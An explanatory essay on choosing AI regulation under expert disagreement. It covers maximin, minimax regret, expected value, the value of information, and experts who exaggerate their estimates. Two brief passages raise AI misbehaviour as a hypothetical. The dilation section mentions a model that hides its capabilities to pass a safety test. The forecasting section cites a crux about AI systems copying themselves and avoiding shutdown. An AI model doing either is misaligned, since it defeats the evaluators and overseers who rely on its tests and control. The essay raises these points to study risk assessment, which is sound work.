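This argument draws on a result by Abraham Wald. Suppose a decision procedure does not minimise expected loss under any prior probabilities. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved under "some weak conditions" that another procedure then does at least as well whatever the truth is, and that this second procedure does minimise expected loss under some prior. In symbols, if r(θ, d) is the average loss from procedure d when θ is the true state of the world, there is a d* with

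r(θ, d*) ≤ r(θ, d) for every θ.

When there are finitely many states, the theorem requires that the decision maker can choose by lottery, that losses have a lower limit, and that the best attainable results can be reached exactly, not just approached. With infinitely many states, it may also need "improper" priors, whose probabilities don't add up to 1.

The ban considered earlier, which costs 70 and removes all the risk, shows how the theorem works. The two possible states are that a catastrophe would happen without new rules, and that it would not.

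| Option | Loss if a catastrophe would happen | Loss if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1,000 | 0 |
| Testing duties | 510 | 10 |
| Strict limits | 260 | 60 |
| Ban | 70 | 70 |
| Lottery: 40% testing duties, 60% ban | 246 | 46 |

As shown earlier, this lottery does better than strict limits in both states. It also minimises expected loss for anyone who puts the risk at 12%, so it is the kind of alternative the theorem guarantees. Strict limits minimised maximum regret only because the calculation left out lotteries.

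With lotteries allowed among the original three options, minimax regret would recommend a 79% chance of testing duties and a 21% chance of strict limits. The largest regret would fall from 25 to 19.8. Only someone who put the risk at exactly 16.7% would be willing to choose this way, since at any other probability one of the two laws is better. (Few parliaments would pick a law by lottery, so this matters more in theory.)

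The theorem helps much less in choosing among the original three options, because each is best at some probability. It doesn't identify the right probability or show that a government should settle on one before choosing. A government could choose by minimax regret and work out the implied probability afterwards.

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, treats maximin as a shortcut for constructing a prior. It can draw attention to beliefs a policymaker had not considered, but the policymaker should still inspect the implied prior and discard it if it makes no sense. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* warns that the worst-case prior may also fit the data very poorly. In the worked case, a government that follows maximin should be able to explain why it acts as if the risk were above 16.7% when two of its three experts say 3% or less. It can fairly reply that no evidence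 singles out a lower figure either.

Sims also thought talk of robustness could mislead central banks. The studies he criticised guarded against errors in a model's coefficients but assumed away larger doubts, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether the bank could lose control of falling prices.

### Refusing a certain gain

Wald's theorem covers one decision problem at a time. Someone who makes several decisions could act on a different probability in each, and Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this can be irrational. Suppose a person's set of probabilities for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers them two bets, one straight after the other:

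- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The person knows from the start that they will be offered both bets, and learns nothing about the weather between the two offers. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability takes at least one, because A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But across the whole set of probabilities, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality allows the person to refuse both bets, and maximin requires them to do so if they judge each bet alone.

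Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all:

- The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, and would then accept both. But if the evidence can't justify a belief of exactly 45%, it is odd that it should justify valuing a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45.
- Refusing A could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make B attractive. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make people more confident that it will rain.
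- The person could refuse A and plan to accept B. But someone who cares only about money faces the same prospects from B whether or not they refused A earlier, so Elga sees no reason why the plan should bind them.

Isaac Levi accepted the consequence instead. He saw no obligation to use the same probability in two different choices.

A simpler reply is that a person who follows maximin will take both bets if they look ahead. Once they have taken A, they will also take B, because B turns a position with a worst expected value of −$5 into a certain $5. If they refuse A, they will refuse B too and end up with nothing. A person who follows minimax regret will take both bets even without looking ahead, since the largest regret from taking A is $5, against $12.50 for refusing it, and the figures for B are $7.50 and $10.

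Elga's bets are therefore mainly a problem for rules that permit whatever the set doesn't rule out. Bradley and Steele (2014) consider his assumptions too strong, and argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks the argument falls short.

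Governments may be more likely than individuals to lose out by following maximin, because their departments decide separately. If one department refuses A and another refuses B, the government misses the gain from taking both, which a single budget office would have noticed.

### Plans that people abandon midway

Dynamic inconsistency means making a plan and later wanting to abandon it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. This never happens to someone who maximises expected value under one probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use an urn example in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* to show that it can happen under maximin.

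The urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A player chooses between two tickets, and somebody then draws a ball:

- The free ticket pays $10 if the ball is black or yellow.
- The flexible ticket costs $1.
  - If the ball is yellow, it pays $10.
  - If the ball is not yellow, the player hears this and bets on a colour.
    - Black pays $10 if the ball is black.
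    - Red pays $10 if the ball is red.

Before the draw, the player prefers the flexible ticket and plans to bet on red. That plan wins on 80 of the 120 balls whatever the mix, so its expected value is $5.67 after the fee. The free ticket might win on only the 40 black balls, so its worst expected value is $3.33.

Suppose the player now hears that the ball is not yellow. The probability of red could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and that of black from one third to 1. The worst expected prize is now zero for red and $3.33 for black, so the player switches to black. They have therefore paid $1 for the same prizes the free ticket offered. Red had looked safe only because yellow would make up for any shortage of red, and yellow is no longer possible.

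Each of the three main replies has a drawback. In one, the player foresees the switch and takes the free ticket, but this means giving up the plan they liked best. In similar cases, the player would even pay to avoid free information.

Another reply is to stick to the original plan, and Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating beliefs in whatever way keeps that plan optimal. Here the player would rule out every mix with fewer than 20 red balls, which makes the two colours equally attractive. But then the player's beliefs about the urn depend on the prizes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this kind of commitment also makes people respond to sunk costs. If yellow pays nothing, the player plans to bet on black. If the player can pay $3 to add a $10 prize for yellow, they pay it and plan to bet on red. By the time they bet, they know the ball isn't yellow, so they face the same choice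 in both cases.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead require a set of probabilities that is consistent over time. The set must combine every view about how likely a piece of news is with every view about what that news would imply. If the urn has no red balls, "not yellow" has a probability of one third. If it has no yellow balls, black has a probability of one third once the player hears "not yellow". Combining the two gives black a probability of one ninth, although the player knows that a third of the balls are black. With every combination in the set, the player would plan from the start to bet on black and would never change their mind. But the set would include probabilities they know to be wrong, and it would depend on what news they expected.

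Committing to the plan is probably the least harmful of these for a government. Companies invest based on announced rules, so a government has reasons to keep to a plan beyond those of a player who cares only about money.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude from examples like these that the typical choices in Ellsberg's experiments are errors. They count a choice as an error if people would no longer be content with it after someone explained its implications. Many people stick with these choices after hearing that they conflict with Savage's principle, but that explanation leaves out the later consequences, such as the wasted dollar.

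One explanation for people's choices in urn experiments is that they are applying a sensible habit in the wrong place. Someone who offers a bet or sells a used car often knows more than the other side, or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be suspicious, but nobody is manipulating the urn in a laboratory. This explanation gives less reason to criticise a cautious regulator, since companies often do know more about their products than the regulator does.

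Al-Najjar and Weinstein did not extend their critique to minimax regret. In *Rejoinder* (2009), a later reply to commentators, they also accepted that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

One of those commentators was Klaus Nehring. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that a mere distaste for ambiguity can't justify Ellsberg's choices. He thinks the aim should be robustness, which means avoiding arbitrary choices and giving each reasonable view its due. He illustrates it with a version of Pascal's wager in which many gods may exist and each demands exclusive loyalty:

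| Way of life | Its own god exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Secular life | – | −10 | 0 |

Following one faith is better than a secular life only if the probability that its god exists is above 5%. If there are more than 20 faiths and the evidence for each is the same, their gods can't all be that probable, and choosing one faith would mean favouring it for no reason. Nehring concludes that the secular life is the robust choice, even for someone who can't assign a probability to any of the gods.

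His own rule gives each option a score under each of the most extreme views:

score = (highest expected loss − option's expected loss) / (highest expected loss − lowest expected loss),

where the highest and lowest are taken over the options that no rival beats under every view. The decision maker picks the option whose lowest score is highest. In the worked case, and leaving lotteries aside, testing duties score 0.84 under the 0.1% view and 0.82 under the 25% view. Each of the other options scores zero under one view, so the rule selects testing duties.

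Like minimax regret, the rule has the drawback that its answer can change when the available options change. If the only options were no new rules and strict limits, the government would have to toss a coin under this rule. Nehring himself expects it to prove too simple. His argument against replacing ignorance with one compromise probability is stronger. A person who treats unknown possibilities as equally likely gives "catastrophe" a 50% probability if the only alternative is "no catastrophe", but 33% if that alternative is split into "minor harm" and "no harm".

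### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The experts in the worked case agree on what counts as a loss, but members of other groups may differ in both beliefs and values. In the 1990s the economist Philippe Mongin proved that such a group generally can't maximise one expected value and also respect every preference its members share, unless it adopts one member's outlook.

Some shared preferences don't deserve respect, so overriding one doesn't necessarily count against maximising expected value. Suppose one minister wants a technology released and another wants it stopped. A proposed law would put the technology through a trial and release it if it passed. A pass is worth 10 to the first minister and −10 to the second, and a failure the reverse. Each is 90% sure that the trial will produce the result they want, so each expects a gain of 8 and would support the law even if it also meant a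 loss of 1 for each of them. Whatever the result, one would then gain 9 and the other would lose 11. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because it depends on beliefs that can't both be right.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that a group should have to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. They gave the example of two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win. They proved that, under this weaker condition, a group that maximises expected value must use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their values. The theorem gives some support to pooling but doesn't specify the weights.

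Agreement for different reasons is not always spurious. The sceptic who supports testing duties for their side benefits and the expert who fears a catastrophe can both be right. When people have the same values and all prefer one option to another, that option is also better under every average of their probabilities. A government therefore needs to check for spurious unanimity mainly when a policy's supporters want different outcomes from it.

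### The weights and the very small probabilities

The choice of weights in expected-value reasoning is arbitrary too. The table shows how moving weight between the three views changes the result in the worked case, with the lowest expected loss in bold.

| Weights on 0.1%, 3% and 25% | Average probability | No new rules | Testing duties | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1.8% | **17.8** | 18.9 | 63.6 |
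| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.5% | 34.6 | **27.3** | 66.9 |
| Equal | 9.4% | 93.7 | **56.8** | 78.7 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 15.6% | 156.2 | **88.1** | 91.2 |
| 15%, 15%, 70% | 18.0% | 179.7 | 99.8 | **95.9** |

The first two rows represent similar opinions but lead to different laws, and no evidence about an unprecedented event could settle which opinion is right. A defender can answer that the choice changes only where two options are nearly equal. In the first row, testing duties cost only 1.1 more than no new rules. That is reassuring only if the weights are roughly right, because under the 25% view the same choice makes a difference of 115.

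Very small probabilities cause more trouble. Suppose another expert warns of a one-in-a-million chance of a far larger disaster, with a loss of 100 million units, and the policies would reduce this risk in the same proportions as before. This adds 100 to the expected loss from no new rules, 50 for testing duties and 20 for strict limits. The equal-weight totals become 193.7, 106.8 and 98.7, so strict limits are best. If the chance is one in ten million, the totals are 103.7, 61.8 and 80.7, and testing duties are best again. The choice therefore depends on which of two probabilities is right, and nobody could tell them apart. *How to think about an uncertain future* makes a similar complaint about some arguments for prioritising the far future, which rely on highly uncertain calculations as long as the numbers are large enough.

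A government could ignore probabilities below some threshold. But it would then ignore every one of a thousand independent one-in-a-million risks, even though together they add up to about 0.1%, the sceptic's entire estimate of catastrophe. If it instead capped the size of the losses it counts, it would have to treat any two disasters above the cap as equally bad, even if one was a hundred times larger.

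Maximin doesn't solve this problem. If one view in the set combines a tiny probability with a large enough loss, the maximin choice depends only on that view, whereas an average at least limits its weight. Nehring's rule avoids the problem but, like Nash's bargaining formula, doesn't account for the size of the stakes.

### Whether sets leave too much undecided

Some philosophers worry that imprecise probabilities give too little guidance. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural extension of expected value to sets of probabilities, but in the worked case maximality permits all three policies. Some conclude that over the very long run, where people are unaware of many possible consequences, concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

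In a July post, Grilo (2026) rejects that conclusion because he agrees with Elga (*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*) that probabilities should be precise. A precise probability does make the decision clearer, but if the evidence supports that number no better than nearby ones, the extra guidance doesn't come from the evidence. The complaint that imprecise probabilities give too little guidance is also weaker against maximin and minimax regret, which usually do select an option.

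The philosopher John Broome has advised climate policymakers to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". The natural worry is that the best policy under one guess might be disastrous under other estimates the evidence allows. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) compares Broome's advice with robust satisficing, the norm behind much robust decision making, which favours options that do well enough across the widest range of views.

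Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the earlier objection to counting futures, that it brings in hidden probabilities, may also apply to counting views. If exactly one view is correct, any measure of how many views there are looks like a way of assigning each view a probability, and averaging the views with those probabilities gives a single probability of the event. In the worked case, spacing the views evenly from 0.1% to 25% would amount to giving the event a probability of 12.55%. A defender of counting views can reply that the set as a whole represents the evidence and no single view is correct. That reply doesn't work for counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

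Mogensen and Thorstad also argue for counting the views under which an option is good enough, rather than best. With the same even spacing, testing duties are best under 59% of the views, strict limits under 33% and no new rules under 8%. If an official splits testing duties into two nearly identical versions, each is best under about 29%, and strict limits win. Elections have the same problem when two similar candidates split the vote. Counting the views under which an option is good enough avoids this, provided the standard is fixed in advance, such as an expected loss below 100. A standard based on regret can bring the problem back, so they prefer a fixed one, especially for catastrophes. Maximising expected value also avoids vote-splitting.

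### When the dispute makes a practical difference

The case for expected value gives a government good reason to work out which probabilities its choice implies and to consider linked decisions together, though it doesn't establish which probabilities are right. Defenders of using sets of probabilities have a strong case for keeping several when the evidence can't separate them, but every way they have found to keep plans stable has a drawback.

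The two sides would often choose the same policy anyway. Suppose the government in the worked case keeps the estimates of 0.1% and 3% and varies only the highest one.

| Highest estimate | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% to 16.7% | Testing duties | Testing duties | Testing duties |
| 16.7% to 36.4% | Strict limits | Testing duties | Testing duties |
| 36.4% to 46.9% | Strict limits | Strict limits | Testing duties |
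| Above 46.9% | Strict limits | Strict limits | Strict limits |

At 25%, minimax regret leads to the same decision as expected value, even though it uses a set, like maximin. The sharpest disagreement is between maximin and the other two rules. A government would need to settle the philosophical question of whether to prefer minimax regret to averaging only if the highest estimate rose above 36.4% or its experts' weights were far from equal.

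## Whether to resolve the disagreement before acting

The choice of rule would matter much less if the government could find out which expert is right. It can commission a study before acting, but studies cost money, and the risk continues while it waits. To decide whether a study is worth the money and the delay, the government can estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects its decision to be if it learns the answer to a question before deciding.

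### What an answer is worth

The calculation has five steps:

1. Name the question that divides the experts, worded so that they would agree afterwards on what the answer was.
2. List the possible answers, with a probability for each.
3. Ask every expert what they would believe about the risk after each answer.
4. Find the best option after each answer. If it is always the same one, the study has no value for this decision, however interesting it is.
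5. Otherwise, compare the expected improvement with the cost of the study and of the delay.

Naming the question in dispute is hard because people often leave out the claim their argument depends on. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76% of conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person use another's breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities, which can show where the two disagree.

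Wording also causes trouble. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, asked forecasters what would follow if AI progress became three times as fast. METR defined the speed-up carefully but still saw signs that participants had understood it differently.

To put a number on the value of an answer, write L(a) for the average expected loss of option a under the government's weights. The value of learning for certain which view is right is

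value of perfect information = min L(a) − Σ wᵢ × min L(a, pᵢ),

where each minimum is over the available options. Real studies give only partial information. If a study can produce several results e, each with probability P(e), then

value of partial information = min L(a) − Σ P(e) × min L(a | e),

where L(a | e) is the average expected loss once the government has updated its weights on the result.

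In the worked case, the government would choose testing duties on the equal-weight average, with an expected loss of 56.8. If it first learned which view was right, it would choose the best option for that view, and its loss would be 1, 25 or 110, depending on the view. These losses average 45.3, so learning which view is right is worth at most 11.5 units. This is also the average regret of testing duties, (9.5 + 0 + 25)/3.

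The figure ranges from about 8 to 17 across the five sets of weights compared in the discussion of expected value. A study that could settle the matter for 5 units would therefore be worth buying under all five sets, even though they lead to different laws.

"Perfect" information here means only knowing the right probability. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen without new rules would be worth 32.5.

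The answer is worth more under minimax regret, since it cuts the largest regret from 25 to zero. Under maximin it is worth nothing, because only the worst case counts. The government would choose strict limits without a study. In the worst case, the study would show that the 25% view is right, and the government would still choose strict limits and face an expected loss of 110. It would save 59.2 if the sceptic turned out to be right, but that saving doesn't count under maximin.

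### An imperfect test and the cost of waiting

Suppose researchers can run a trial with two possible results, alarming and reassuring. The result has a 90% chance of being alarming if the 25% view is right, and a 90% chance of being reassuring if either of the other views is right.

With equal weights, the chance of an alarming result is about 37%. That result would raise the government's average estimate from 9.4% to 20.7%, and strict limits would then have an expected loss of 101.5, compared with 113.7 for testing duties. A reassuring result would lower the estimate to 2.8%, and testing duties would still be the best option. Only an alarming result would change the decision, reducing the expected loss by 12.2 units, so the trial is worth 0.367 × 12.2, or about 4.5 units.

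A trial's value depends heavily on its accuracy. A trial that is right 80% of the time is worth only 0.6 units, and one that is right less than about 78% of the time is worth nothing, because neither result would change the choice.

Now add a cost of delay. Suppose the decision covers ten years, with costs and risk spread evenly, and the government leaves the technology unregulated until the trial ends. If the trial takes a fraction t of the period, the expected loss is

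93.7t + 52.4(1 − t),

compared with 56.8 for adopting testing duties at once. Waiting pays only if t is below about 11%, or 13 months. If the trial itself costs 1 unit, the limit falls to about 10 months.

The table gives the limits for a free study that identifies the right view with certainty, again assuming no new rules in the meantime.

| Rule | Choice without a study | Value of the answer | Longest wait worth accepting |
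|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Testing duties | 11.5 | 24% of the period |
| Minimax regret | Testing duties | 25 (cut in largest regret) | 18% of the period |
| Maximin | Strict limits | 0 | None |

The answer has a higher value under minimax regret but justifies a shorter wait, because every month without rules adds to the regret if the 25% view is right.

Governments can regulate while they do more research, though they often treat the two as alternatives. If testing duties apply while the trial runs, and the government can replace them afterwards at no extra cost, the delay causes no loss compared with adopting them permanently. A trial costing 1 unit is then worth running as long as the result arrives in the first 78% of the period.

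### Keeping later choices open

That calculation assumes the government can still change course when the result arrives. The value of being able to change course is called option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if better information will arrive later, replacing uncertain quantities with their averages can make an irreversible step look better than it is.

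Suppose the government adopts testing duties now and learns halfway through the period which view is right. If it can then move to any option, its expected loss is 51.1, which is 5.8 lower than if it had to keep the duties. If it can only tighten the rules, the reduction is 4.2. If it can only relax them, the reduction is 1.6. Being able to tighten helps more in this case because testing duties fall further short if the most alarmed expert is right than if the sceptic is.

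Lax policies can be hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. Businesses also come to depend on a technology and will resist limits on it.

Strict policies can be hard to reverse as well. Specialists move abroad, companies that comply may want the rules kept as a barrier to newcomers, and officials rarely want to be the ones who relaxed a safety law. Strict limits can also stop the work that would show whether they are needed. A decade without a catastrophe looks the same whether the limits prevented one or there was never going to be one. In climate policy, too, both waiting and acting can be hard to reverse, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and money spent on a power station can't be recovered.

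The advice to "keep options open" therefore favours steps that are easy to undo in either direction, rather than automatically favouring one side. Such steps include licences that come up for renewal, staged releases, laws drafted in advance with agreed triggers, and requirements that companies produce evidence. An expiry date makes a rule easier to drop, but it also gives opponents a fixed date on which to end a rule that is still needed.

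### When free information does harm

A government that maximises expected value never has a reason to refuse free information. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a similar one decades earlier. In the notation above,

Σ P(e) × min L(a | e) ≤ min L(a).

The government could ignore the result and take the option it preferred beforehand, whose average loss over all the results is L(a). Choosing the best option after each result must do at least as well.

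The theorem assumes that the information is free, that the government will update by Bayes' rule, and that learning the answer changes neither the options nor the losses. The last assumption can fail. For example, research into how a technology could cause mass harm may help someone cause it.

With a set of probabilities, the theorem can fail even when these conditions hold. Suppose the chance of drawing red from Ellsberg's second urn is somewhere between 10% and 90%. Somebody draws a ball, tosses a fair coin and hides both. A bet on heads costs $4 and pays $10, so its expected gain is $1 under every view.

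The player can first hear, for free, whether the ball and the coin "match", meaning red with heads or black with tails. If they match, the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is red, so the probability of heads becomes the probability of red, which is somewhere between 10% and 90%. If they don't match, heads goes with black, and the range is the same. Either answer turns a precise probability of 50% into a wide range, an effect called dilation.

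After either answer, the worst expected result of the bet is a loss of $3, so a player who follows maximin refuses it. Before hearing the answer, the same player would pay up to $1 not to be told. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that rules for sets of probabilities can lead people to pay to avoid free evidence in this way. Minimax regret avoids the problem in this case because taking the bet risks a regret of $3, while refusing it risks a regret of $5.

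In a 2016 paper, Bradley and Steele accepted that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise probabilities. They preferred rules that permit people to refuse free evidence over rules that sometimes require them to refuse it, which counts against maximin. A government could also commit to the bet before hearing the answer, but this has the drawbacks already described for such plans.

Dilation occurs only when the meaning of the evidence depends on the thing in dispute. AI testing can come close to this. If a model passes a safety test, one expert may conclude that it is safe, and another that it has learned to hide what it can do. Before paying for a test, the government should ask both experts how they would interpret each possible result.

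### Searching for the questions that divide AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done the most systematic work on what evidence would settle the dispute over AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions, tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Neither group changed the other's views much. Critics suspected that the groups had not spent enough time on each other's arguments.

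Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues made a longer attempt in April and May 2023, which they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online, and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

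The two groups' median estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 0.10% and 25%, the extreme views in the worked case, and ended at 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

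Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals intended for them, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power.

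The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of a wider range of disasters from AI over the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

The study measured the value of information by how far an answer would be expected to change someone's estimate. A government needs to know whether the answer would change its decision, which can be a different matter. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good question with a concerned person whose estimate is 25%. This person sees a one in five chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to 6.2%; otherwise, it would rise to 29.7%. The question is only a small fraction as informative as an oracle, but in the worked case it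 would move this person from strict limits to testing duties one time in five, and it is worth 6.3 units to them.

In other cases, resolving the disagreement would not change the decision. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. If the loss in the worked case were 100,000 instead of 1,000, strict limits would be best at any probability above 0.17%, so a government would gain nothing from learning whether 1% or 25% was right.

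In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds. The researchers turned these interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each would affect their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

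The popular questions set a low standard for comparison, since the best of them scored only 0.28% of the maximum possible. The best new question, at 6.34%, asked whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. A government can't wait that long for an answer. The second best, at 3.55%, asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do things like freeze many citizens' assets or block their votes. Only eight people rated the questions, so the exact ranking means little.

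### Which questions have been answered since

Some of the early questions, mostly those about how capable AI would become, now have answers. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These answers have done little to show which camp is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from 2022, on AI and other subjects, that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters had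 been further off than experts, which is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of progress. But participants in the 2023 study had already said that many capability milestones would not change their view of the risk much. They thought the question about self-copying systems would change it, but that question runs until 2030 and seems to have no agreed answer yet.

Experts on the institute's regular panel still disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Opinions about AI's importance have since moved a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters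 gave nine months apart, on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. This convergence is on the size of AI's effects, not their danger.

It is harder to tell whether estimates of catastrophe have moved. In 2022 the median expert in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the institute's expert panel gave 5% in May and June 2026. The two groups were recruited separately, so the difference may only reflect who took part.

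The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did find one question with a large effect: how fast AI will progress by 2030. The median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The rapid scenario is demanding, since it requires AI to match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Like most of the cruxes from 2023, this question should be answered by about 2030.

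In the worked case, a government that shared the median expert's view would not need to wait for the answer. Testing duties are the best option at 10% and tie with no new rules at 2%, so it would adopt them now whichever answer it expected. The answer would be more useful to someone whose estimates fell on both sides of 16.7%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun putting such conditional questions to AI models, which can answer far more of them than people can. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combines forecasts from four leading models, whose median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6% in September 2026. Their combined estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the condition that progress over the next six months was faster than they had forecast. This could be a cheap way to screen hundreds of candidate questions before taking the best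 ones to experts. The four models' own estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they can't neutrally settle a disagreement among experts.

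## Experts who exaggerate to move the decision

All the rules so far treat each estimate as what the expert believes. But a decision rule gives experts a reason to report some numbers rather than others. An expert who wants the government to pass a particular law can work out which estimate would lead to that law, and report that instead.

### The report that tips each rule

Suppose two experts in the worked case honestly report 0.1% and 3%. A third believes the risk is 10% but wants strict limits, perhaps because they think a catastrophe would cost 2,000 units rather than the 1,000 the government assumes. If the third expert also reports honestly, log-odds averaging gives 1.5% and selects no new rules, while every other rule in the table below selects testing duties.

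A sceptic can also be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose two experts on another panel honestly report 2.5% and 3%, while a sceptic believes 1.5% and so prefers no new rules. If all three report honestly, every decision rule again leads to testing duties.

| Rule | Alarmed expert gets strict limits by reporting | Sceptic gets no new rules by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | above 16.7% | no report works |
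| Minimax regret | above 36.4% | below 1% |
| Equal-weight average | above 46.9% | below 0.5% |
| Log-odds average | above 99.6% | below 1.06% |
| Median (the middle report) | no report works | no report works |

Maximin is the easiest rule to push upwards, and the sceptic has no influence over it. Log-odds averaging has nearly the opposite bias. The choice of formula therefore also determines which side can easily sway the result by exaggerating.

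The alarmed expert's false report would also lead the government to think that they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when much of their disagreement is about how bad it would be.

The sceptic has no hidden aim and simply trusts their own estimate more than the panel's. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, show that this is enough to cause exaggeration. In their model, the experts want the same outcomes and know one another's beliefs, and a planner averages their reports. The reports move towards the extremes. With two possible outcomes and n experts, the average ends up at

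median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the experts' true estimates. For the original three views of 0.1%, 3% and 25%, this gives 25%. The two lower experts report zero and can go no lower, so the most alarmed expert reports 75% and gets exactly the average they want. Honest averaging gave 9.4% and testing duties, but strategic averaging gives strict limits, as maximin does. For rare events, the alarmed side simply has more room to exaggerate.

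### What an interested adviser can convey

A government that suspects exaggeration can discount what it hears. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can still convey through what economists call cheap talk, meaning claims that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can check.

Suppose the right strictness for a rule is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An adviser knows the right level but the minister doesn't, and the adviser always wants a rule 10 points stricter than that level. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10. The minister would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would then add 20, and soon the minister could learn nothing from an exact figure.

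The adviser can still report honestly using two vague messages, "low" if the right level is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The minister responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. An adviser who knows the right level is 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 the adviser prefers 15, and above 30 they prefer 65. They have no reason to exaggerate, because the two responses are so far apart that a false "high" would overshoot the level they want by too much.

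An adviser with a bias of 2 points can usefully send up to five different messages, but one with a bias of 25 or more can convey nothing. The "high" message covers 70 points and the "low" message only 30, so reassurance from someone who favours strict rules is more informative than a warning from the same person. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes (2024), full honesty is possible if the adviser and minister want the same thing, and talk is useless if one's gain is always the other's loss.

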